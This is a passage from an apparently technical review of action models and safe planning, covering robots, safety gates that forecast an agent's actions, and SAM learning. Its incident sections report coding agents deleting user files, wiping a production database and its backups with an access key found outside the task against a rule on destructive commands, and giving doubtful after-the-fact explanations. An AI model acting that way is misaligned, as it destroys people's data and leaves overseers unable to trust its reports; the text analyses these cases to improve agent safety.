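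|---|---|---|
| Precondition: kettle-full | The water is still cold | The robot makes the same plan again |
| Effect: burner-hot | The burner is hot after heat-kettle | The robot waits, and no fire starts |
| Conditional effect: fire | The towel is burning | The fire has already started |
| Variable: fire | Nothing | The robot reports success |

Only the missing effect ends well, and only because the hot burner gives a warning before it does any damage. With the missing precondition, the failed attempt leaves the state unchanged, so a deterministic planner returns the same plan again. This loop continues until something corrects the model or rules out the failed action.

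Many monitors also check less than this one. *GenPlanX* (2025), a system that plans and carries out office tasks, checks whether each action had its expected effects. A kitchen robot with that kind of monitor would confirm that the water is hot and go on to the towel without checking the burner, because the model doesn't list a hot burner as an effect.

Checking preconditions as a plan runs can still miss harmful actions. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests error detectors on simulated records of people doing household tasks. Some records contain mistakes typical of cognitive impairment, such as making instant coffee without stirring it. A person could physically carry out every action in these records. Except when the person uses the wrong object or tool, the faulty records satisfy every precondition in the simulator's rules, so a detector that looks only for violated preconditions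 would miss them. Harmful robot plans can also pass such a check, since nothing physically prevents a robot from putting a towel on a hot burner.

Klassen and colleagues suggest that monitors should track side effects as well as progress toward the goal. This would help with changes that the vocabulary can express and the sensors can detect, if those changes are reversible or slow enough to stop.

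Irreversible actions are the harder case. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that maintains equipment on the Moon. In one mission, a power unit fails and the only good replacement module is inside a unit that is still running. Removing it permanently damages a connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes. One rule they tested comes from FF-Replan, a planner that does not try to anticipate deviations (*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*). Under this rule, the rover acts on unverified assumptions and replans when one proves false. The rover took a hazardous action in 7 percent of 21,000 trials.

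Their own method lets the rover try a reversible action on an assumption, because a mistake wastes only time. Before an irreversible action, the rover must verify every listed precondition with its sensors or with Earth. With this method, the rover took no hazardous action in the same trials. Its median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verifies preconditions before every action.

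The method coped with some omissions. In several repair missions, the model did not include the fact that a closed shutter or a faulty module could make a reset fail. The reset failed although all its listed preconditions held, but the failure was visible and did no damage. A language model then inferred the cause from the equipment data, and the rover completed 20 of 21 such runs.

The guarantee against hazardous actions still assumes that actions change only what the model lists. The same list determines which actions count as reversible. If a kitchen robot can lift a towel back off a burner, putting it there counts as reversible in a model that omits fire, and the robot may do so after only assuming that the action's preconditions hold. Even if a designer marks the action as irreversible, the robot verifies only the listed precondition, that the towel is on the counter, which is true.

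## Software agents that misjudge what a command does

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model issues commands to a computer, reads the output and chooses the next command. Such an agent usually has no written action model, though language models can produce one in PDDL or Python on request. What it learned about commands from the manuals, forum answers and scripts in its training text serves as an unwritten action model. When an agent creates a folder and then moves files into it, it relies on the folder existing, which is an effect of the first command and a precondition of the second. An unwritten model can also lack preconditions and effects, and nobody can read through it to find the gaps.

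### Testing a model that nobody wrote down

Researchers look for these gaps by asking models to predict what an action will do. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, showed three language models the state of a website or desktop program and an action, and asked which of two states came next. The models chose correctly 77 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did worse when they had to write out the whole procedure for a task in advance. Only 50 to 65 percent of these procedures agreed with the program's tutorials, but 85 to 95 percent did when the prompt included relevant tutorial pages. Part of that gain may have come from scoring the procedures against the same tutorials. Still, the models seem to have known how software generally behaves but not the details of the particular program.

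*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether models account for preconditions in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulator. The models had to predict the result of actions that were impossible at that moment, such as putting down an object the agent wasn't holding. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted success for 86 percent of these actions, while Qwen3.8-27B did so for 25 percent and Gemma-4-31B for 27 percent. The small model behaves as if most actions had no preconditions, and its predictions mostly describe an action's intended result.

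### The folder that did not exist

Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. On July 21, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025), it destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out. Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that mkdir, the command that creates a folder, failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files, one after another, to a folder that did not exist.

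The Windows command for moving files has conditional effects. In Gupta's reconstruction, they were roughly these:

```
move file to D
  when D is a folder:      the file is now inside D
  when D does not exist:   the file is now named D
  when D is another file:  the file replaces D
```

The first file therefore took the name intended for the folder, and each later file overwrote the one before it, so only the last one was left. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the changes, it tried to fetch the files from the missing folder.

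The main fault was a false belief about the state. In the agent's forecast D was a folder, so only the first line of the listing applied. Whether or not the agent knew the other two lines, they would not have changed the plan, because their conditions never came true in the forecast. The same was true of the kitchen robot's rule about towels and hot burners. Listing the folder's contents after mkdir, or after the first move, would have exposed the error while most of the files were still intact. Gupta also blames the lack of such a check.

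### The deletion that included the backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by its founder, Jer Crane, dated April 25, 2026, describes a data loss the previous afternoon. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the company's system. It found a mismatch in the login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

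The agent needed an access key to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the service commands. The volume held the live customer database, and deleting it also deleted its backups. The newest other backup was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the bookings of customers who were arriving, so Crane helped them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

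Railway later recovered the data, as Crane announced on April 27 (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. The people involved also had gaps in their understanding. Crane didn't know what the key allowed, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

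The effects of the command were unusual but documented. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion made through the API took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had run into it on April 13. An agent that had learned about Railway mainly from descriptions of the website could easily expect the wrong effect, although there is no evidence that this one did.

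Railway responded by changing what the command does. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1 that customers can now undo API deletions for 48 hours as well, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays deleting the backups. An agent with the same gap in its action model can still send the request, but someone has two days to notice and undo the deletion. Railway also addresses the gap itself by offering written instructions that tell agents how the platform works.

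### Four faults that can occur together

These incidents involve four faults. The agent may fail to foresee an effect, be wrong about the current state, break a rule it was given, or have access that its task doesn't require. Two reports from Cursor users add another way to miss an effect. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent was trying to delete one empty folder. It put the deletion command in nested quotation marks, which Windows read differently than the agent intended, and the command applied to the whole drive. The user lost about 200 gigabytes and had to reinstall Windows. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* (2026) describes the same fault on another user's D: drive. The agent probably knew what deleting a folder does, but it wrote a command that did something other than what it intended.

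| Incident | Unforeseen effect | False belief about the state | Rule broken | Unneeded access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Possibly: a move can replace a file | The new folder exists | None known | None: the task was to move these files |
| PocketOS | Loss of the live data and backups | Possibly: the volume belongs only to staging | No destructive commands unless the user asks | A key to the whole account |
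| Cursor, C: and D: drives | Quotation marks change the target | None known | None known | Ability to delete from the top of the drive |

The PocketOS case shows why the faults need separate treatment. Even if the agent had been right about the volume, it would have deleted a staging volume that nobody had asked it to delete. More accurate predictions might have saved the live data, but they would not have made the agent follow its instructions. A key that worked only for domains would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent believed. Crane complains that Railway's keys could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that keys limited to one workspace or project existed, but admits that the broadest key was the easiest to create.

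A rule against destructive commands also depends on the action model, because the agent has to predict which commands will destroy something. This is obvious for the command volumeDelete but not for moving files into a new folder, so the rule would probably not have stopped Gemini CLI, which predicted no loss. Users can instead require an agent to ask before certain kinds of action, whatever it predicts. Anthropic's Claude Code has such settings, but Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let the agent decide alone, partly to save time.

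### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

The table's entry on staging comes from the PocketOS agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a record of what happened before the command. The model was answering an accusing question after the deletion, and a language model can produce a fitting answer to such a question whether or not the answer is true. Chen and Chen cite earlier research showing that models' explanations need not reflect what drives their decisions.

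Gemini's explanation of what happened to the files was probably wrong. According to a forum thread, *Another AI fail*, it told Gupta that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". Gupta concluded that the files had overwritten each other, so no such location existed. One commenter in the thread also objects that the agent's account makes no sense.

Some explanations that agents give for their errors sound candid but don't identify the cause. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that Claude had deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which the professor later recovered from Dropbox. The agent blamed its "own carelessness", which could mean that it failed to foresee an effect, was wrong about which files had copies, or broke a rule.

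A log of the commands and their output is better evidence, and Gupta published one. It shows what the agent did and what it could have read on the screen, but not what it expected each command to do. Any reasoning the agent recorded before running the command gives better evidence of that expectation. Researchers could also restore the session to the moment before the command and ask the same model many times what the command will do.

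### Forecasts before each action

Some developers add a safeguard in which a language model predicts the consequences of a proposed action and compares them with a list of safety rules before the agent acts. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate blocked any eligible action whose predicted risk was too high, and the agent had to propose another, which went through the same check.

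Zhao and colleagues tested four models in two environments. HarnessAudit has office and business tasks that limit which tools, records and information the agent may use. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks with safety checks, such as switching off an appliance before cleaning it. In the main comparison, the same model chose the actions and made the forecasts. The first columns below show scores from 0 to 100 for respecting the limits in HarnessAudit. The last two columns compare runs without forecasts to runs with blocking.

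| Model | Adherence: no forecasts | Adherence: optional | Adherence: blocking | Digital task completion | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

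Blocking raised adherence for all four models in the digital tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, only Gemini clearly improved, and GLM got worse. The agents had plenty of room to improve there, since without forecasts they completed 78 to 99 percent of the tasks, but no more than 28 percent with confirmed safety.

Blocking is also expensive. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that language models process, and blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens per digital task as running without forecasts and about 3.2 times as many per household task.

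Optional forecasts made little difference to safety, partly because the agents seldom asked for them in the household tasks. GPT never asked, and Gemini, which asked most often, did so in 16 percent of runs. In the digital tasks, the agents consulted the forecast in 25 to 47 percent of runs and usually changed their next action afterward. But they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one at a recorded rate of at most 20 percent.

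A forecast can itself omit a precondition. In one household run with blocking, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate stopped the pour and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow this, so the advice had left out a precondition. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor still noted the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it. The run failed both its safety and goal checks. Such advice might help explain why the share of attempted household actions that failed rose from 6 to 13 percent for GPT under blocking, although it fell from 22 to 17 percent for Qwen.

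### Missed risks and altered warnings

Zhao and colleagues measured the forecasts separately by having seven models predict risks in recorded runs. Because most actions are harmless, many of the models could be accurate overall while missing a large share of the risky ones. Recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags, fell sharply for several models when they had to judge a later action instead of the agent's next one. In the household tasks, recall tended to be weak when the model received only general safety advice or rules from other tasks.

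When a predictor misses a risk, its forecast can give an agent a reason to act. In one digital task, an agent that could request forecasts was about to file a compliance report and asked for one because filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violation and gave a risk of zero. The agent cited this result as a reason to go ahead, and the evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent might have filed the report anyway, so the case doesn't prove that the forecast caused the breach.

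Zhao and colleagues also altered the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. The table gives Qwen's results on the digital tasks. It includes a version that replaced the forecast with the real outcome from a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment that let the system try the action first.

| What the gate and the agent received | Adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 | 83.6 |
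| Normal forecasts with blocking | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgment and advice reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real outcome from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety can improve without faithful use of the prediction. The result with unrelated text is less surprising given that the researchers changed the explanation but kept the predictor's judgment of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block the same actions. The agent then had to find an alternative without knowing what was wrong, which probably explains why it completed less work. With Gemini, missing, unrelated or damaged explanations lowered both scores, so the explanation did matter for that model.

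Reversing the judgment made the gate block actions that the predictor had classified as safe and allow those it had classified as risky. Adherence still rose, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. Gemini reached a perfect adherence score of 100 while its task completion fell to 4.7. An adherence score therefore means little without the completion score.

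### When the forecast is exact

Trying an action in a sandbox removes errors in predicting its effects, to the extent that the sandbox reproduces the real environment. This raised Gemini's adherence from 72.2 to 82.4, but for Qwen and GLM it worked no better than an ordinary prediction. All three models still committed violations, partly because the sandbox tests one action at a time and a later decision can undo the benefit.

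In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) also found that exact forecasts often don't help. They gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families access to a perfect simulator, a copy of the environment in which the agent could try any action without consequences. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes to target squares and moving objects with a robot arm. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and had the largest drop, 8 percentage points.

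The simulator omitted nothing, so the failures came from how the agents used it. Some kept replanning without making progress, and others misread the results or used the simulator only to confirm a plan they had already chosen. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though this may be partly because agents made more calls on harder problems. Requiring every agent to simulate before acting lowered average success further. The models are older than those of Zhao and colleagues, so newer ones may use a simulator better.

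Chen and Chen got a more favorable result by not letting the agent decide when to simulate. At each of 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, a model rated four candidate actions, one of which was impossible. The researchers varied only the contents of a short note attached to each action. They counted a choice as correct if it lay on a shortest route to the goal.

| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
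|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The real outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Every model chose better when the notes gave real outcomes, so the notes did affect their choices, but the models' own forecasts didn't help. Llama's forecasts repeated its mistakes about preconditions. In one decision, the agent was already standing at a garbage can that held the CD it needed. Llama predicted that going to the garbage can would reveal the CD, which led it to rate that useless move above picking up the CD. The two larger models recognized more of the impossible actions, but mostly ones they had already rated lowest.

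Asking Llama to check preconditions before writing its forecast cut the share of impossible actions it predicted would succeed from 86 to 32 percent, but it also began to reject a quarter of the possible ones. The check improved no model's choices by more than 1.3 points. Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it received forecasts from Qwen, a more knowledgeable model. The same forecasts did not help Gemma, whose knowledge was already about equal to Qwen's.

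A second predictor therefore helps only if it has information the agent lacks. Zhao and colleagues also tested separate predictors, keeping Qwen as the agent and using Gemini or DeepSeek to make the forecasts. Blocking raised adherence by 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than the 8.3 points with Qwen's own forecasts, although the starting scores differed slightly.

Chen and Chen found that a model's own forecasts can help it over whole tasks. In 134 new household games, forecasts raised Qwen's success rate from 81 to 90 percent, about as much as real outcomes did. But when Qwen followed a forecast that an object it needed was in a place it had not visited, the forecast was right only 32 percent of the time. Most of the benefit seems to come from memory, since a note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place raised success to 87 percent. With the note, the agent wasted fewer steps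 on places it had already searched. Forecasts raised Gemma's success rate from 71 to 77 percent, which only matched its rate when it acted without rating its options.

This kind of reminder can keep an agent from forgetting a fact, but it can't supply one the agent never had. If Gemini CLI had written a forecast before each move, it would probably have repeated its mistaken assumption that the new folder existed. For PocketOS, the missing information was in Railway's documentation, and a predictor that looked it up could have warned about the backups. A sandbox could also have revealed the loss, but only if someone had copied the backups into it along with the volume.

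## Conservative planning

A robot carrying out a faulty plan may discover a missing precondition or effect too late. Stern and Juba mention tiny medical robots inside a patient's body, which would probably be unable to replan after a failure. Their method, conservative planning, allows an action only in states where the traces prove what it will do. Every plan then works as predicted, but the planner can fail to find a plan for a solvable task.

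### SAM learning

The method first builds a strict action model, a step Juba and colleagues call SAM (Safe Action Model) learning. For each action, the learner begins with every literal as a precondition and no effects. It then goes through the traces, deletes every precondition that was false before some execution of the action, and adds to the effects every literal that the action made true.

The initial preconditions contradict each other because they include both "burner-hot" and "not burner-hot". An action that appears in no trace keeps all these preconditions, so a planner can never use it. The finished model is ordinary PDDL and works with any standard planner.

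The household robot's vocabulary has six facts and therefore twelve literals. The table shows heat-kettle across the three traces from mornings when the burner was already hot.

| After | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All 12 literals | None |
| Trace 1 | kettle-full, burner-hot, towel-on-counter, not towel-on-burner, not water-hot, not fire | water-hot |
| Trace 2 | The same, without towel-on-counter | water-hot |
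| Trace 3 | kettle-full, burner-hot, not towel-on-burner, not fire | water-hot |

The result has both true preconditions and two unnecessary ones, and it lacks the effect burner-hot. In the kitchen task the burner starts cold, and no action in this model heats it, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

If a fourth trace shows someone heating a full kettle on a cold burner, the learner deletes burner-hot from the preconditions and adds it to the effects. If people in the traces also put towels on the burner only when it was cold, put-towel-on-burner keeps the precondition "not burner-hot". Given enough traces of the other two actions, the planner finds the plan that waits for the burner to cool, and the plan that starts a fire is invalid. The model requires a cold burner because no trace shows what happens when someone puts a towel on a hot one, and it contains nothing about towels catching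 fire.

### Why the plans work

Stern and Juba call a learned model M′ "safe" with respect to the real model M if the following holds for every state s and action a:

```
If a is applicable in s under M′, then
  (1) a is applicable in s under M, and
  (2) M and M′ give the same next state.
```

SAM learning meets condition 1 because it deletes a precondition only when a trace shows the action succeeding without it. The model therefore keeps every real precondition, so any state that satisfies the model's preconditions also satisfies the real ones.

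For condition 2, every effect in the model is real, because the action visibly caused it. The harder case is a real effect that no trace shows, as when heat-kettle heats the burner. The burner was hot after every execution, and since no trace shows it changing, it must have been hot before every execution too. The learner keeps any fact that was true before every execution as a precondition, so the model allows heat-kettle only when the burner is already hot. In those states the missing effect changes nothing, and the model correctly predicts that the burner stays hot.

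The first step of a plan leads to exactly the state that M′ predicts, so the second step starts from a correctly predicted state, and so on to the end. Therefore, every plan that is valid under M′ is also valid in reality.

A model that merely fits the traces has no such guarantee. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with the correct effects and no preconditions fits every trace of successful actions. They also prove that no safe model that fits the traces allows more plans than the one SAM learning produces. Deleting any precondition that SAM learning keeps would be a guess, because some model that fits the traces has that precondition.

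### How many traces it takes

Stern and Juba prove that the planner rarely misses a solution once it has enough traces. A sufficient number m is

```
m ≥ (2 ln d)|A|/ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))
```

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take, which is 2 for true-or-false facts. The user chooses ε, the acceptable probability that the planner finds no plan for a new solvable task, and δ, the acceptable probability that the traces are so unrepresentative that this promise fails. For 20 actions and 30 true-or-false facts, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

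```
m ≥ (2 ln 2 × 20 / 0.1) × (30 + log₂ 800)
  ≈ 277.3 × 39.64
  ≈ 11,000
```

The proof divides ε equally between two causes of failure. The first is that a task needs an action missing from the traces. Actions that each occur in less than ε/(2|A|) of traces together account for at most ε/2 of tasks, and m traces very probably include all the more common actions. The second is that superfluous preconditions block the solution. If a set of preconditions would block more than ε/2 of solutions, each new trace leaves the set intact with probability at most 1 − ε/2, so the set almost never remains intact after thousands of traces.

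To cover all possible sets at once, the proof counts d options for each variable in an action's preconditions, but it omits the option that the variable is not a precondition. With that option included, the same argument requires about 13,300 traces in the example.

Every plan works however few traces there are, so ε does not measure the risk of a bad plan. ε applies only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the traces. A robot that moves to a household with different habits would still make only plans that work, but it might find far fewer.

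### Actions with parameters

The original method treats every combination of an action and its objects separately, so a truck's trip from A to B says nothing about a trip from B to C. Juba and colleagues extended it to lifted actions, which are templates such as move(truck, from, to). Each recorded trip then counts as evidence about all trips, and the number of traces no longer depends on the number of objects:

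```
m ≥ (1/ε)(2 ln 3 · L + ln(1/δ))
```

L is the number of ways to fill in the facts with the actions' parameters. In a small delivery domain with three actions and two kinds of fact, L is 6, and 324 traces are enough for ε = δ = 0.05.

In practice, the learner needed far fewer traces than the bound. It recovered the real model from one trace in eleven of twelve standard domains and from two traces in the other. FAMA also recovered the real models, but it needed up to four traces and usually more recorded steps, such as 52 instead of 16 in one problem about painting floor tiles. The bound has to hold even for the least helpful traces, whereas the traces in these tests came from a planner solving tasks with many objects, so the same action probably recurred in varied circumstances.

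The lifted version assumes that an action's parameters are always different objects. Suppose instead that the only trace of a two-parameter action uses the same cup for both parameters, and the cup ends up wet. The learner can't tell whether the action wets the first object, the second or both. Juba and colleagues handle such cases by writing several restricted versions of the action, each usable only where the traces determine the outcome, but the number of versions can grow exponentially.

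The guarantee also lapses if a precondition concerns an object that the action doesn't name, such as the stove's gas valve.

### Conditional effects

The proof fails when actions have conditional effects. Suppose put-towel-on-burner appears in two traces. In one, the burner was cold and nothing was burning. In the other, someone threw the towel over a flaming pan on a hot burner, and the fire kept burning. Because the burner's temperature and the presence of a fire differed between the traces, SAM learning removes both from the preconditions. Neither trace shows the action starting a fire. The learned model therefore allows the robot to put a towel on a hot burner and predicts no fire.

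*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* introduced Conditional-SAM for this situation. For each action and literal, it keeps a list of conditions under which the action might make the literal true. If no trace shows the action making the literal true, the model allows the action only where the literal is already true or none of the conditions still on the list holds. In the example, a hot burner is still on the list for fire, so the model forbids putting the towel on a hot burner unless something is already burning.

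Conditional-SAM assumes complete and error-free traces, and at most one condition for each result of an action. It also requires n, the maximum number of literals in a condition, to be set in advance. The number of traces required grows exponentially with n. For 20 actions and 30 facts, with ε and δ as before, the bound is about 1.4 million traces for n = 1 and 55 million for n = 2. The same work proves that the number of traces required grows exponentially for every learner with this guarantee.

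The experiments used six domains, five with 100 available traces and one with 52. With the learned models, planners solved all test problems in Satellite, Maintenance and Miconic, 25 percent in CityCar, fewer than 20 percent in Briefcase and none in Nurikabe. In CityCar and Briefcase, the learned models allowed at least 99 percent of the actions that were actually possible in the test states. The planners failed when they ran out of time or computing resources, probably because the learned preconditions were so complicated. In CityCar, additional traces reduced the number of solved problems because they let the learner include an action for destroying roads, which made the model larger and harder to search. The developers of OHCAM, a later learner for conditional effects, also found Conditional-SAM too restrictive.

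### Quantities and chance

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* extends the method to quantities such as fuel or distance. Its learner, N-SAM, assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold. The states where an action works then form a convex region, so every point between two working states also works. N-SAM allows the action inside the convex hull of the recorded states, the smallest convex region that contains them, and estimates the effects by linear regression.

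If the assumption is false, N-SAM can learn an unsafe model. Suppose a robot can step over a bar 20 centimeters high and walk under one at 150, but can't get past one at 80. From traces of the two successes, N-SAM would learn a model in which the robot can also get past the bar at 80.

With n numeric variables, N-SAM needs at least n + 1 recordings of an action that differ in enough ways. Otherwise, it forbids the action in every state. In a farming example with three variables, it rejects an action even though three recordings show it working. The improved version, N-SAM*, builds a lower-dimensional hull from the recordings it has, so it can allow an action after a single recording, at least in the recorded state. In the experiments, its models were at least as good as N-SAM's, and significantly better in two domains.

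For some numeric preconditions, even one as simple as x ≤ y, no safe learner can guarantee that a fixed number of successful traces will be enough for it to permit most valid uses of the action. The safety proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide.

When actions have random outcomes, a learner can't guarantee that every plan reaches its goal. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, prove a weaker result for an algorithm called SAM+. SAM+ learns an interval for each transition probability, and with high probability every interval contains the true value. The best policy under the learned model then reaches its goals almost as often as the policies that produced the traces, or more often, so it may still fail often if they did.

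Juba and Stern assume that the parts of a state change independently. Suppose a towel catches fire with probability 0.3, and a fire always sets off the alarm. A model that treats these two changes as independent would give a fire without an alarm a probability of 0.21. Deng and Juba (2026) drop this assumption in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*. Their algorithm instead requires each action to have only a few possible sets of effects, such as "fire and alarm" or "neither", but each set can contain any number of facts.

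### Traces with hidden facts

*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) considers traces in which some facts are sometimes hidden. Its simpler algorithm, PI-SAM, learns about a fact from an execution only if the fact is visible both before and after the action. Seeing an empty kettle before an action shows that the action doesn't require a full one, but if the kettle's state is hidden afterward, the action may have filled it. A model that deleted the precondition and allowed the action with an empty kettle could therefore predict the wrong state.

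If a fact is always hidden, the problem is unsolvable, because the fact might be a precondition of any action and so no safe model can allow any action. Le and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability that a fact is visible both before and after an action when it matters for learning. If each fact is visible 30 percent of the time, independently in each state, it is visible both before and after an action 9 percent of the time, and the bound on the number of traces is about eleven times as high as with full visibility.

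In experiments on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, the learner needed 6 recorded steps to learn the correct preconditions with full visibility, 55 when each fact was visible 30 percent of the time, and 563 at 10 percent. Across ten domains, PI-SAM never allowed an impossible action in the test data, while FAMA's precision, the share of the actions it allowed that were possible, fell as low as 0.77. Both learners allowed at least 80 percent of the possible actions.

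A second algorithm, EPI-SAM, can also use indirect evidence. If the water was cold before two actions and hot after them, and the state in between was not observed, EPI-SAM records that at least one of the two actions heats water. It then passes this uncertainty to a conformant planner, a program that looks for a single plan guaranteed to work under every remaining possibility.

Unlike the image-based system of Kikaj and colleagues, all of these learners treat visible values as correct, so they remain vulnerable to sensor errors. Juba and colleagues believe a version could be made to handle random errors if the error rates are known, but it would be safe only with high probability.

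### Tasks left unsolved

A conservative planner reports that no plan exists both for impossible tasks and for solvable tasks whose solutions it can't prove correct from the traces. Suppose 90 percent of tasks are solvable and the planner fails to solve a tenth of those. It then reports "no plan" wrongly for 9 percent of all tasks and correctly for 10 percent, so nearly half of these reports are wrong.

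Aineto and Scala's framework can separate some of these cases by deriving two models from the same traces. The pessimistic model never allows a wrong step, while the optimistic one allows every plan that could be valid. If even the optimistic model yields no plan, the task is impossible. If only the optimistic model yields a plan, the traces are not enough to tell whether the task is possible. This is the case for the kitchen task after the first three traces.

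More traces would narrow the gap, but the robot can't produce useful ones by following its own conservative plans. These plans use an action only where all its remaining candidate preconditions hold, so executing them never rules out a precondition. The outcomes also always match the predictions, so no new effects appear. Someone else has to use actions in states where the model doesn't allow them, or the robot has to run experiments that may fail. Walsh and Littman's earlier learner ran such experiments by making optimistic assumptions about each action and correcting them after failures.

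### Accurate forecasts of harm

*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* defends the word "safe" partly by arguing that a planner can impose other safety requirements on the model's predictions and rely on them to hold in reality, though someone still has to supply those requirements.

In one of the paper's examples, a flu medicine causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type, and the paper states that a safe model would never permit the medicine for them. Under the paper's own definition of safety, this is true only while the traces don't reveal the cause of the reaction. If nobody with the rare type has taken the medicine, Conditional-SAM can't rule out an effect on such patients, so it forbids the treatment for them. Once the traces show that the blood type is the cause, the algorithm lists the reaction as a conditional effect and allows the treatment.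 A planner whose only goal is to cure the flu could then prescribe the medicine even though it correctly predicts the reaction.

The guarantee also covers only facts in the model's vocabulary. If the kitchen model has no fact for fire, and its traces include towels on hot burners, the planner can choose a plan that starts a fire. Every fact in the model still turns out as predicted, so the model counts as safe. A missing variable can even invalidate the guarantee if it affects facts that are in the model. Suppose the gas valve was open in every trace but is shut today. A model without a fact for the valve will wrongly predict that the water gets hot.

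Because of the result on hidden facts, engineers may be tempted to leave out facts their sensors can't detect. If a valve's position is in the vocabulary but can't be sensed, the learned model allows no actions. Leaving the position out gives a model that allows many actions, but that model is safe only if the position doesn't affect whether those actions work or what they do.

### Planners that limit change

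If a model predicts a harmful change but the goal doesn't forbid it, a planner can still avoid the change by limiting side effects in general. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define three objectives for doing so:

- A fluent-preserving plan changes as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal. ("Fluent" is a technical term for a fact that can change.)
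- A policy-preserving plan disrupts as few as possible of the plans that other agents already have.
- A goal-preserving plan leaves as many as possible of other agents' goals achievable, by any route.

Their main example is the truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, set on a grid. Animals can't enter oily cells, and the truck can clean up to three of them. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can instead clean cells along the way so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a detour. This plan blocks only the goal of reaching the wood, but it disrupts two of the animals' original plans, because the raccoon also has to change its route.

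The table shows what planners achieved on this example with each objective.

| Objective | Facts changed | Animal plans disrupted | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the factory only | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Policy-preserving | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | 6.5 s |
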